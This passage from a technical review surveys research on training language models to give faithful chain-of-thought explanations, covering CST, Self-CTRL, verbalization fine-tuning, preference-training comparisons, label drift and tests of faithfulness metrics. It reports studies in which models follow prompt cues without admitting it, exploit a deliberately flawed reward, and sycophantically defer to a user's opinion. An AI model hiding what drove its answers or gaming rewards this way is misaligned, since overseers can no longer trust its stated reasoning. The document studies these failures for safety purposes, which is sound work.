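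In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds the user's opinion that it wasn't. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answers "no" to this prompt but "yes" when the opinion is removed. A simulator that sees only the "no" will probably predict "no" for the prompt without the opinion too, so $F_{\text{answer}} = 0$. After training, the model writes in its reasoning that the act would usually count as unacceptable, then adds "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The simulator can now predict "yes", so $F_{\text{reasoning}} = 1$. The difference of 1 means that the reasoning helped the simulator, whereas −1 would mean that the reasoning misled it.

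The loss for a positive example $(r^+, y^+)$ and a negative example $(r^-, y^-)$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The first term makes the positive example more likely and the second makes the negative one less likely. The weight $R$ is 5 when the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. Unlike DPO, this loss does not use a reference model.

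If $p_\theta$ is the probability of a whole chain of thought, the second term has almost no effect, because a text of more than 100 words has a probability close to zero and $1 - p_\theta$ is already close to 1. The term would matter more if the program applied it to one token at a time. Hase and Potts saw little difference between values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, which suggests that the positive examples account for most of the training effect.

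The weight $R$ can also change the model's answers. The answer-only simulator usually fails when a cue changed the answer, so the heavily weighted examples are mostly ones where the model followed a cue. Training on them teaches the model to follow cues as well as to admit their influence. Hase and Potts set $R$ to 5 because this kept the rate at which cues influenced large models roughly constant, and they warn that a higher value can raise that rate.

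### How well it works on cues

As with the reward for matching influence and mention, plain accuracy would favor constant silence when most cues have no effect. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}$$

Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cues that it wrongly classifies as influential. A simulator that always or never predicts a change scores 0.

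On SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends, CST raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false-positive rate stayed below 3%. If that rate is taken as 3% throughout, the G-mean rises from $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.97} \approx 0.34$ to $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.97} \approx 0.92$. This 58-point gain is inconsistent with the paper's summary, which reports gains of 31 to 48 points across four datasets that include SNLI. The recall figures may come from a single run. Even the smaller gains are large, and the answer-only score barely changed, so the reasoning must have become more informative.

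Prompting achieved much less than CST. With the best of four prompts, which described the simulation test in detail, Qwen3-235B still scored 25 points lower than it did after CST. The improvement from CST also carried over to new subjects. After training on cued questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model gpt-oss-20b improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions. CST usually changed task accuracy by no more than one or two points.

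However, the answer-only baseline may be too easy to beat. Hase and Potts note that their simulators rarely guess that a cue changed the answer unless the reasoning says so. Karvonen and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, whether removing a hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer to an MMLU question. From the transcript alone, Opus detected 75% of influential hints with a false-positive rate of 10%, which gives a G-mean of 0.82. Some cases were probably easy, because when Qwen's answer was correct and matched the hint, it would usually have given the same answer without the hint. The models and test sets differ, so this figure can't be compared directly with those for CST. But it shows how much a capable reader can infer without the model admitting that the hint influenced it, so a developer should use such a reader for the baseline.

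### Smaller gains on other kinds of change

Results on general counterfactuals improved far less. On SNLI, access to the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points before training and 2.4 after. On ethical questions about justice, the benefit rose from 1.5 points to 3. On everyday moral questions and law questions, accuracy also rose for the answer-only simulator, so training had made the model's answers more predictable without making its explanations more useful. There was no gain on MMLU.

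One reason may be that the model can't tell what its explanation needs to cover. In a further experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original one. To help the simulator, the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It learned to guess the cue, so it might discuss a comment marking the correct answer when the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion. A related question can differ from the original in many more ways, so guessing is even less likely to work.

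Cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, were also difficult. Training on cues that favor an option raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72%, but training on cues against an option raised it only from 53% to 57%. The model had seen these four cues in training and fitted the training questions perfectly, so the failure was in applying what it learned to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly. The result is still surprising, because in a two-option question, a cue against one option is in effect a cue for the other.

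Hase and Potts trained separate models on cues and on general counterfactuals and found no transfer between them. For example, a model that learns to report a professor's influence on its answers doesn't also learn to state the principles it applies across related questions.

### Changing the explanation or the behavior

CST doesn't control whether a better score comes from the model's explanations or its answers. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) can train the two separately. A model writes a rule describing how it handles a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. It separately responds to a request from that category. Several judge models score how well the response fits the rule, and reinforcement learning then updates the rules, the responses, or both.

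Updating only the rules made them much better predictors of the model's behavior. When another model used the rule to write requests that should be refused, the trained model refused 92% of them, compared with 36% before training. The normalized simulatability gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Updating only the responses cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but it did not make the rules more informative, and the normalized gain fell to −0.29.

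Without safeguards, the models tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for every situation. Almost any response can be judged consistent with that rule, so it gets a good score even though it predicts nothing. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions and by using judges with conflicting ethical views, who should disagree about a vague rule. The training requests must also include some that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that a vague rule fitted its responses as well as a precise one. CST is less exposed to this problem because its simulator must give a specific answer, which can be wrong.

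### Rewriting or sampling the good examples

When a model's chains of thought seldom mention a cue's influence, they provide few positive examples to learn from. CST solves this by rewriting the reasoning. The alternative is to sample many chains of thought and reinforce those that happen to support a correct prediction. Hase and Potts compared the two approaches on cued MMLU questions, using one chain per question for rewriting and eight for sampling.

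| Measure | Rewriting | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of about 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on new cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length after training (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

The setup of the comparison even favored sampling, because Hase and Potts let the simulator reason before predicting. Sampling did very poorly with their usual simulator, which answers immediately.

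Sampling is slower partly because a group of samples may contain no admission to reinforce, as can also happen with *faithful@k*. Rewriting produced a usable example for nearly every cued question.

The difference in length suggests another problem with sampling. Longer reasoning is more likely to contain what the simulator needs, so rewarding successful samples also rewards length. But Cheah and colleagues' reward made explanations shorter, so length can become a textual proxy whether the reward favours longer or shorter explanations. Rewriting avoids this problem in this case because the positive and negative examples are about equally long.

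Rewriting works less well for general counterfactuals, where there is no single cue to name. Even after ten attempts, it succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time, so CST combines it with 16 samples in that setting.

### Teaching admissions before reinforcement learning

*Verbalization fine-tuning* (VFT) also rewrites reasoning, but its purpose is to keep a model open about cues when later training rewards it for exploiting them. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers. When a cue changed the answer and the model didn't say so, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the model's reasoning from the uncued question so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the cued answer. When the cue made no difference, they kept the uncued reasoning unchanged. They then trained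 the model on these examples with SFT.

Reinforcement learning followed, using a deliberately flawed reward that favoured the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The table compares VFT with two alternatives, no preparation and training the model to ignore cues, on five cues that did not appear in VFT.

| Preparation | Influence acknowledged before RL | Influence acknowledged after RL | Undetected exploitation after RL |
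|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of all responses that followed a cue without acknowledging it. All three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time after reinforcement learning, so VFT made the exploitation visible without preventing it. Training the model to ignore cues worked well at first, but reinforcement learning with the flawed reward reversed the effect.

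The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not directly reward acknowledgment. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already tends to mention cues can exploit them more easily through its written reasoning. However, the five cues did appear during reinforcement learning. In a separate run that also left three cues out of reinforcement learning, the VFT model acknowledged their influence 74% of the time, and undetected exploitation was 15%, compared with 63% without VFT.

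Hase and Potts also compared the two methods on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. CST improved the G-mean by 27 points and VFT by 5. This comparison covered only VFT's fine-tuning, whereas VFT's largest gain in the original experiment came during the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Does rewriting teach a stock confession?

CST's rewriting instructions closely prescribe what the new reasoning contains. If the cue changed the answer, the reasoning must include a strong argument for the answer the model gives without the cue, then a statement that the model will switch because of the cue. If the cue changed nothing, the reasoning must include a statement to that effect. The trained models follow this pattern closely. On a legal question, Qwen3-235B argues for option A, then says that it will defer to a Stanford professor and answers B. The admission therefore has stock wording, but it could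 still be accurate if the model makes it only when a cue changed its answer.

The G-mean can test whether a model confesses indiscriminately. Suppose the model confesses with probability $q$ whether or not the cue influenced its answer, and the simulator predicts an influence exactly when the model confesses one. Recall and the false-positive rate then both equal $q$, so the G-mean is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is at most 0.5. CST's score of 81% on new cues is well above that. The false-positive rate below 3% on SNLI is further evidence that the model confesses selectively.

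A simpler rule could still explain the results on the new cues, though. These cues all name an answer, as the training cues do. They include a user's memory from school, the model's supposed answer in an earlier call and a message from a Ouija board. Cues also pointed to the wrong option 80% of the time. A model could therefore do fairly well by confessing whenever it gives an answer that the prompt suggested and that its own reasoning doesn't support. Such a confession would usually be true for these cues, but the rule wouldn't cover influences that don't name an answer. A rule this narrow would also explain the failures on cues against an option and on general counterfactuals.

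The confession may also help cause the switch it describes, because the model writes it before answering, and a sentence announcing a switch to B makes B more likely. This is an improvement if the model used to switch silently and now does so openly. It would be a fault if the model began to follow cues it would otherwise have ignored, so a developer must also track how often cues change the answer.

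Other experiments did produce confessions that were about as common without influence as with it. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended explanations, it attributed its verdicts to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 82% of those where it didn't. Its training conversations contained no planted user opinions, so it had not been trained to tell these cases apart. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, did better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

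The VFT model confessed selectively at first but later became less selective. Before reinforcement learning, it avoided false confessions for 97% of harmless new cues. The average of this rate and the acknowledgment rate started at 68%, rose to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57%. If the model was acknowledging 94% of influential cues by then, it was also confessing to about 80% of harmless ones. By that point it followed nearly all cues, so few were harmless and constant confession was rarely wrong. The model also began confessing on prompts with no cue, writing phrases such as "I notice my data indicates" in the middle of ordinary reasoning.

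A prompt with two cues would give a sharper test. Suppose a professor's opinion and a comment in the metadata both point to B, and removing the opinion changes the model's answer while removing the comment does not. An accurate confession would name the professor's opinion. A model that has only learned to confess when the prompt suggests the answer it gave would have no basis for choosing between the cues.

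## Turning scores into pairs and keeping the labels valid

A developer who wants to use DPO has to turn scores into pairs, whether the scores come from a changed prompt, an altered reasoning step, a probe or a simulator. The developer has to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt, which two to keep, and what those two should have in common. The labels on the pairs also have to stay correct as training changes the model they describe.

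### How many responses to sample

Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer, and Sun and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for each question. Both teams then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical gap between best and worst is 2.3 standard deviations with five responses, 3.1 with ten and 4.3 with 40. Sampling 40 responses instead of five therefore takes eight times as much work but less than doubles the gap.

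Whether that is practical depends on the measurement. On one A100 graphics processor, Sun and colleagues needed about 0.04 seconds per chain of thought to cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer (early answering), 3.9 seconds to insert a mistake, and 20 minutes to unlearn the steps. At those rates, scoring 40 chains for one question takes under two seconds with early answering and more than 13 hours with unlearning.

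Sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst gives a clearer difference in faithfulness, but it also widens the difference in any other feature that correlates with the score. Suppose length has a correlation of only 0.3 with the score. In a random pair, the higher-scoring response is the longer one about 60% of the time. This rises to about 70% for the best and worst of five responses, and to about 83% for the best and worst of 40.

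### When the scores are noisy

The main reason to pair the best response with the worst is that scores contain errors. Suppose each measured score is the response's true faithfulness plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For two responses picked at random, the measured order is wrong when the difference in errors is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign. Each condition has a probability of one half, so 25% of random pairs are in the wrong order.

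Now take the best and worst of five. The measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the typical gap is $g = 2.33 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.29$. Half of the variance is error, so the best estimate of the true gap is $g/2$, and this estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the true order is reversed is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2}\right) = \Phi(-1.64) \approx 0.05$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 5% of pairs with this gap are therefore in the wrong order. Across all questions the figure is nearer 8%, because on some questions the five scores lie close together. Dropping the questions with the smallest gaps would lower it.

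A developer who can take ten measurements per question could score ten responses once each or five responses twice each. At the typical gap, scoring ten responses once gives an error rate of 1.5%, and scoring five twice and averaging the scores gives 1.0%. The larger sample yields a somewhat wider true gap (2.2 against 1.9), but scoring twice also shows how large the random error is, which the developer needs to know.

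None of this helps with errors that repeat. If a detector counts every appearance of an inserted word as an admission that the word had an influence, it will make the same mistake on the second measurement. A larger sample then makes it more likely that the chosen response benefits from the mistake.

Pairing with the worst response did more than teach the model to avoid its worst explanations, since its best ones improved by a similar amount. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA with LIME, the average worst correlation among five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079, and the average best rose from 0.313 to 0.335. Admoni and colleagues emphasize that the weakest explanations improved most, by 57% in this setting, but that percentage is large mainly because the worst of five started near zero.

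### What the two responses should share

If the two responses in a pair differ in something besides faithfulness, most obviously their answers, the model can learn that difference instead. Admoni and colleagues fixed the answer before sampling explanations of it, and both responses in a FRIT pair end in the same answer. Sun and colleagues ranked all 40 chains of thought together and describe no such restriction. Accuracy rose in all their runs on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that come with a relevant fact. After DPO on early-answering scores, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy went from 79% to 99%. A jump that large may mean the chosen responses often had better answers as well as better scores. On a set of logic questions, accuracy hardly changed on average, so any such effect depends on the dataset.

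The developer can match length within each pair, for example by requiring the two responses to be within 10% of each other, or balance it across the dataset, so that the chosen response is the longer one in half of the pairs. Balancing keeps more of the data, but a model could still learn that length matters for some kinds of prompt.

The two responses in a pair are easiest to match in style when the same model writes both under the same instructions. When sampling finds no good response, rewriting can produce one, but the chosen responses may then all share phrasing that the rejected ones lack. Rewriting the rejected response too, with instructions to keep its content, would remove that difference.

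Mentions of the cue need different treatment because, for many labels, they are what distinguishes the two responses. The developer can balance the prompts, as Cheah and colleagues did, so that the chosen response mentions the cue in half of the pairs and omits it in the rest.

Once a model reliably mentions influential cues, pairs in which both responses mention the cue become useful. The chosen response might read "My teacher suggested B, so I went with B", and the rejected one "My teacher suggested B, and my own analysis also gives B". If the teacher's suggestion changed the answer, only the first is accurate. Such pairs would teach the model to describe the cue's influence accurately, which Cheah and colleagues' reward could not do because it checked only for a mention.

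Every restriction leaves fewer pairs to choose from. With five responses to a prompt, there may be no two that have the same answer and length but clearly different scores. This is a better reason to sample more responses than the wider score gap that extra samples provide.

### Can a classifier pick the chosen response?

A developer can check the matching before any training:

1. Set aside about 500 prompts and their pairs.
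2. On the remaining pairs, train a small language model to pick the chosen response. Show it the prompt and both responses in random order, but no scores and no activations.
3. Test it on the prompts set aside. Guessing gives 50%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.
4. Repeat with single features, such as length or the number of times the cue appears, to find out what the classifier uses.

If length alone predicts the chosen response 80% of the time, the developer should match the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses and run the check again. FRIT's pairs would probably fail this check badly because they contain out-of-place facts.

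The classifier's accuracy indicates how well a model could fit the pairs by learning about text alone. At 55%, a model could gain little this way, but at 90% it could fit nearly all the pairs without any change in how its explanations relate to its computation. An accuracy above 50% is not always a fault, since a given model's unfaithful explanations do tend to contain some kinds of text more often.

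An accuracy near 50% can also mean that the labels are mostly noise. Measuring a sample of the pairs again will distinguish the two explanations, because the second measurement will often reverse a noisy pair. Noise limits the accuracy any classifier can reach. If 25% of the pairs are in the wrong order, even a perfect judge of faithfulness would agree with only 75% of the labels.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO compared

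SFT is simpler than DPO and needs only the chosen responses. Admoni and colleagues tried both with the same chosen explanations, using Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA. DPO raised the mean rank correlation by 13%, from 0.182 to 0.206, while SFT cut it by 41%, to 0.107. They conclude that the contrast with rejected explanations is essential.

However, a lack of contrast does not easily explain the fall. The model wrote the chosen explanations itself, and they scored about 0.31 on average, so imitating them should have moved the model toward 0.31 or left it about where it was. The drop to 0.107 suggests that SFT also changed something else. DPO may have avoided that change partly because its unusually strong penalty kept the model close to the original. The comparison covers only one model, one dataset and one attribution method.

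Sun and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Averaged over all their measures, the gain was 0.013 with SFT and 0.020 with DPO. SFT improved its target measure in 26 of 30 runs, and DPO did so in 29.

In other experiments, SFT did better than DPO on some tasks. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used probes to label whether a model had really followed the method that its reasoning describes. They gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters these tasks:

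- **Two-step questions**, such as who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. The probe checks whether the model internally represents Justin Bieber, the intermediate answer.
- **Questions with a misleading hint.** The probe estimates whether the hint swayed the model, and a judge model checks whether the reasoning admits it.
- **Two-digit multiplication.** The probe estimates whether the final sum comes from the partial products that the model wrote down or from direct recall.

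The table shows how well the text agreed with the probe, averaged over the three models. The score is an average of two F1 scores, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.663 | 0.541 | 0.543 |
| Misleading hints | 0.585 | 0.646 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| Multiplication | 0.645 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.641 |

SFT and DPO both improved agreement for every model on every task, and DPO was clearly better than SFT on hints. GRPO usually improved agreement the least, and it made agreement worse for Llama on multiplication.

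But the training signal differed between algorithms. For SFT, Hong and colleagues kept every response whose text agreed with the probe, whether or not the answer was right. The reward for DPO and GRPO gave one point for agreement and another for a correct answer. An unfaithful response with the right answer therefore scored the same as a faithful response with the wrong one, which weakened the signal about faithfulness. The labels were also imperfect, since the probes were right on 83% to 91% of held-out examples.

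The weak results for GRPO may not generalize either. Cheah and colleagues got large gains from it with a label computed from two short answers. Sun and colleagues ruled it out because their measurements take too long to run during training. Unlearning does take too long, but by their own timings, early answering could score a group of 16 chains in under a second. Both *CRoS* and Yu and colleagues used tests of this kind as GRPO rewards, with the side effects on length and informativeness described earlier.

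### A comparison without faithfulness labels

Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou reached the opposite ranking in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K and concluded that GRPO has more potential than DPO for improving faithfulness. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.491 against DPO's 0.314 on one faithfulness measure and 0.748 against 0.576 on the other.

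Neither measure depends on how the model reached its answer. The first uses a language inference model to check whether the reasoning entails a reference explanation, and the second uses a judge model to rate coherence and correctness.

The training data had no clear connection to faithfulness either. GRPO rewarded following a format and getting the numbers right. The DPO pairs came from a ready-made set of about 1,200 GSM8K preferences, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not describe how anyone decided which response was better. They also report no scores for the untrained models, so it is unclear whether either method improved anything. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 5.5% after GRPO, which they attribute to using the same training settings at every size. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, with these settings, rewarding correct answers gave the largest model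 clearer and more accurate mathematical writing than training on those preferences did.

### How labels go out of date

A faithfulness label describes the model that the developer measured, so it can become invalid as training changes that model. This loss of validity is called *label drift*. Helpfulness labels don't have this problem, because training doesn't change which of two responses is more helpful.

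Suppose a teacher's opinion changed a model's answer to A, so the chosen explanation cites the teacher. Halfway through training, the model starts to answer A even without the opinion. Citing the teacher is now wrong, but the pair still rewards it. If the model now ranks the explanation that omits the teacher higher, DPO counts that ranking as an error and gives the pair extra weight.

Training a model only on explanations can still change its answers, because the same weights produce both. *Introspective Coupling* measured this effect in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions asked with and without a hint. The model's answers to the hinted questions shifted sharply within the first 1,000 steps. By the end of training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the originals on only about 54% of the questions.

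DPO's penalty offers limited protection because it restrains changes only in the probability of the responses in the pairs. If those responses are explanations and the prompt already contains the answer, the loss does not measure how the model answers questions.

### Measuring again during training

The simplest remedy is to make new pairs periodically. Swaroop and colleagues, who call the problem "faithfulness drift", did this before each round of DPO. Every round used new prompts, so refreshing the labels took little more work than labelling everything at the start. Labels can still become outdated within a round. Swaroop and colleagues did not test how much refreshing helped, and suggest comparing different intervals.

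A developer can also recompute the label at every training step. For a change to the prompt, this takes little extra computation because the influence label depends on two answers and all 16 explanations in a GRPO group share it. The model therefore writes only two short answers in addition to the 16 explanations it is already writing. Attribution scores take far more computation. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed labels become only approximate once the model changes, but they judge that recalculating word scores at every step would take too much computation and might make training unstable.

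Fresh labels also create a problem, because the model can earn reward by changing the behavior being measured. If it stops responding to cues, leaving them out is always correct. Hong and colleagues give a point for a correct answer partly to keep models from settling on one strategy, such as always recalling a product from memory.

Training is sometimes meant to change the model's computation, and when it succeeds, the old labels go out of date. In a multiplication task, Hong and colleagues changed the written partial products and checked whether the model's output changed too. Among the problems where agreement with the probe had improved, the output changed 29% of the time before training and 72% after. The trained model may therefore use a written solution that the original model did not, in which case the same text needs a different label.

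### Holding the behavior steady

The opposite approach is to keep the labels and stop the behavior from changing. One way is to let the original model make every decision and train a second copy only to explain those decisions, as Admoni and colleagues did in one of their set-ups. The labels then always stay valid, but the developer has to run two models, and the explanations come from a different model than the one that made the decisions.

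*Introspective Coupling* keeps one model and adds a penalty on changes in its answers. The model learns to reply to questions such as "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?" The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(e \mid q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question about the cue and $e$ is the correct reply for the original model, which stays fixed throughout. The second term measures how far the probabilities of answers $y$ to ordinary prompts $x$ have moved from those of the original model, $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

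The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question. In the second, the model judged the conduct of a Reddit story's writer, and the cue was a system prompt that framed the story. In the third, the cue was a description of the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher, that could affect whether the model refused a request.

The penalty reduced the change in behavior but didn't eliminate it, so the trained model behaved differently from the original on some test prompts. In these cases, the explanations matched the trained model's behavior 79% of the time on hints, 82% on Reddit stories and 63% on refusals, even though all their labels came from the original model. The researchers call this *introspective coupling*. It also appeared on the hint task in four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

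Without the penalty, the explanations described the original model better than the current one. A penalty weight of about 0.005 was enough to reverse this, and the reversal held at larger weights. The main experiments used a weight of 1.

The researchers tested whether the trained model's behavior had simply become easier to predict by training a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the trained model had explained the original, and well below the trained model's 88% on itself. With few-shot prompting, the untrained model was right only 14% to 18% of the time, so the ability came from the training.

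### Does the explanation use the same computation as the answer?

If a model explains an answer by reusing the computation that produced it, disturbing that computation should affect both the answer and the explanation. The researchers tested this by patching activations between pairs of prompts that had the same hint but different outcomes, and measuring how much each swap changed the answer and the explanation. Across layers and words, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the untrained model.

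The results were less consistent in a second version of the test, which looked at the answer the model gives without the hint. Patching in one direction moved the answer and explanation together, but patching in the other direction did not. The researchers have no explanation for this. The prompts in that version share fewer words, which makes the measurement noisier.

Invented questions, such as which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a crystal, provide better evidence that the model consults its own behavior. While training the model to explain its behavior on the ordinary hint questions, the researchers also trained it to give particular answers to these nonsense questions, but never to explain them. It then explained its behavior on them correctly 90.5% of the time. On new nonsense questions, it was right 79.8% of the time. To be right, it had to name the nearly random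 answer it would give without the hint, which an outside reader would have little basis for guessing from the text.

The model also described its shifted behavior better than its original behavior each time the researchers mixed in more realistic training data, including real user conversations and a set of warm, empathetic replies that makes models more sycophantic. Its explanations could help people notice unintended effects of training, though one of the mixtures lowered the model's scores by almost 7 points on TruthfulQA and about 5 on GSM8K.

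### How close the labels must stay

The researchers hypothesize that coupling depends on whether the labels remain close to the model's current behavior. To test this directly, they replaced the fixed labels with new ones at every step, controlling what share were correct for the current model. Explanations tracked the current model when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, explanations became poor for both the current and original models. The model's answers had moved equally far from the original's at every setting, so closeness to the original model could not explain the difference.

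The 30% tolerance may not apply to label drift, because the errors in this test were random. Drift is more likely to be systematic, with many labels becoming wrong in the same way because the model has stopped responding to one kind of cue. The test also used SFT on short, fixed-format replies, so the threshold may not hold for preference pairs.

The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations that were correct for Llama 3.1 8B, while still penalizing changes in Qwen's answers. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples, but Qwen's explanations still described Qwen better than they described Llama, whatever the mixture of labels. Labels for one model are therefore not always useless for another, though Llama's were clearly worse, with accuracy falling from 88% with Qwen's labels to 69% with Llama's. The result also fits poorly with the 70% threshold, because 53%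 agreement should have been too low. The different kind of error may have contributed to this discrepancy, as may the learning rate, which was five times higher in the threshold test.

The learning-rate results are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, as the researchers point out. At high rates, the model's behavior moved far from the fixed labels, so coupling should have disappeared, but the advantage for the current model grew. Explanations became less accurate overall, but their match with the original model fell faster than their match with the current one. At the lowest rate, where behavior changed least, there was no advantage.

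Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) raises another difficulty because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and the rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. On the hint task, coupling was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and strengthened as the rank rose to 256, even though behavior drifted less than with full training. Swaroop et al. and Sun et al. both trained with rank 64. If the finding carries over to DPO, their models' explanations would not have changed along with their behavior.

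Preference training shows a hint of coupling. Admoni and colleagues scored the trained Llama 3.2 3B's explanations on ECQA against the original model's answers and against the trained model's own. The mean correlation was 0.227 with the original model's answers and 0.247 with the trained model's, compared with 0.225 before training. But when one model produces both the answer and the explanation, the two sets of word scores come from the same weights, which could raise the correlation even if the explanations are no better.

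The method also needs behavior that varies. Aligned models refuse nearly all harmful requests regardless of the user's stated role, so "the answer would not change" is almost always correct, and a model can learn to write it every time. Each model in these experiments learned about only one kind of cue, in one reply format.

Since nobody can yet predict when explanations will keep up, a developer with fixed labels should retest some of them during training. Repeating the original test on 400 prompts at each checkpoint estimates, to within about 5 percentage points, the share of labels that are still correct. If that share falls steadily, the developer can strengthen the penalty or make new pairs before the old ones do much harm.

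## Testing whether training reached the property or a textual proxy

Training a model on faithfulness labels usually raises the score used for training. To find out whether faithfulness also rose, a developer would need to compare the trained model's explanations with a record of its actual reasoning, and no such record exists. The best available substitute is other tests, but those need checking too.

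Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that common faithfulness tests measure a weaker property, which they call self-consistency. Most of these tests alter the prompt or the reasoning and compare the outputs. A model could pass them even if it produces its explanations and its answers by different internal processes, so passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Parcalabescu and Frank also rule out using human labels to measure faithfulness.

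They ran eight tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, shows how this can happen. Its answers on e-SNLI stayed the same whatever happened to its reasoning. It therefore scored 0% on early answering, inserted mistakes and filler, which count an unchanged answer as unfaithful, and 100% on paraphrasing, which counts an unchanged answer as faithful.

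Parcalabescu and Frank set a higher standard for faithfulness than reporting what drove the answer. A model might produce its explanation through a different process from the one that produced its answer and still name the right cause. Removing a hint does show whether the hint mattered, but Parcalabescu and Frank's results make it hard to trust a gain on any single test.

### Editing a model so that the right label is known

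In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava created cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. Suppose an experimenter makes two versions of a model, one that takes the singer Rihanna to be a researcher and one that takes her to be a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version but not the second.

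A good metric, applied to the first version, should therefore score "researcher" above "lawyer". The *diagnosticity* of a metric $\mathcal{F}$ is the share of $N$ such pairs that it ranks correctly:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{F}(u_i) > \mathcal{F}(v_i)\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the faithful explanation and $v_i$ the unfaithful one. Random scores would give 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on two of the four tasks. CC-SHAP is Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison of word scores based on Shapley values.

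| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

No metric was significantly better than chance for every model and task. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations, five of them significantly. But its best score was 0.609, which would put 39% of preference pairs in the wrong order. The filler test did worse than chance on Gemma.

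The high scores for Qwen on facts may also be misleading. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a statement placed in the prompt, so both versions of the model had the same weights. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead, the filler test's score on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the early answering test's score fell from 0.752 to 0.484.

The labels are not always reliable. If an edit works, the edited model should usually give its own explanation a higher probability than the other version's. It nearly always did for facts, but it did less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries. CC-SHAP's most extreme scores, 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, came from that task, so they are weak evidence about CC-SHAP.

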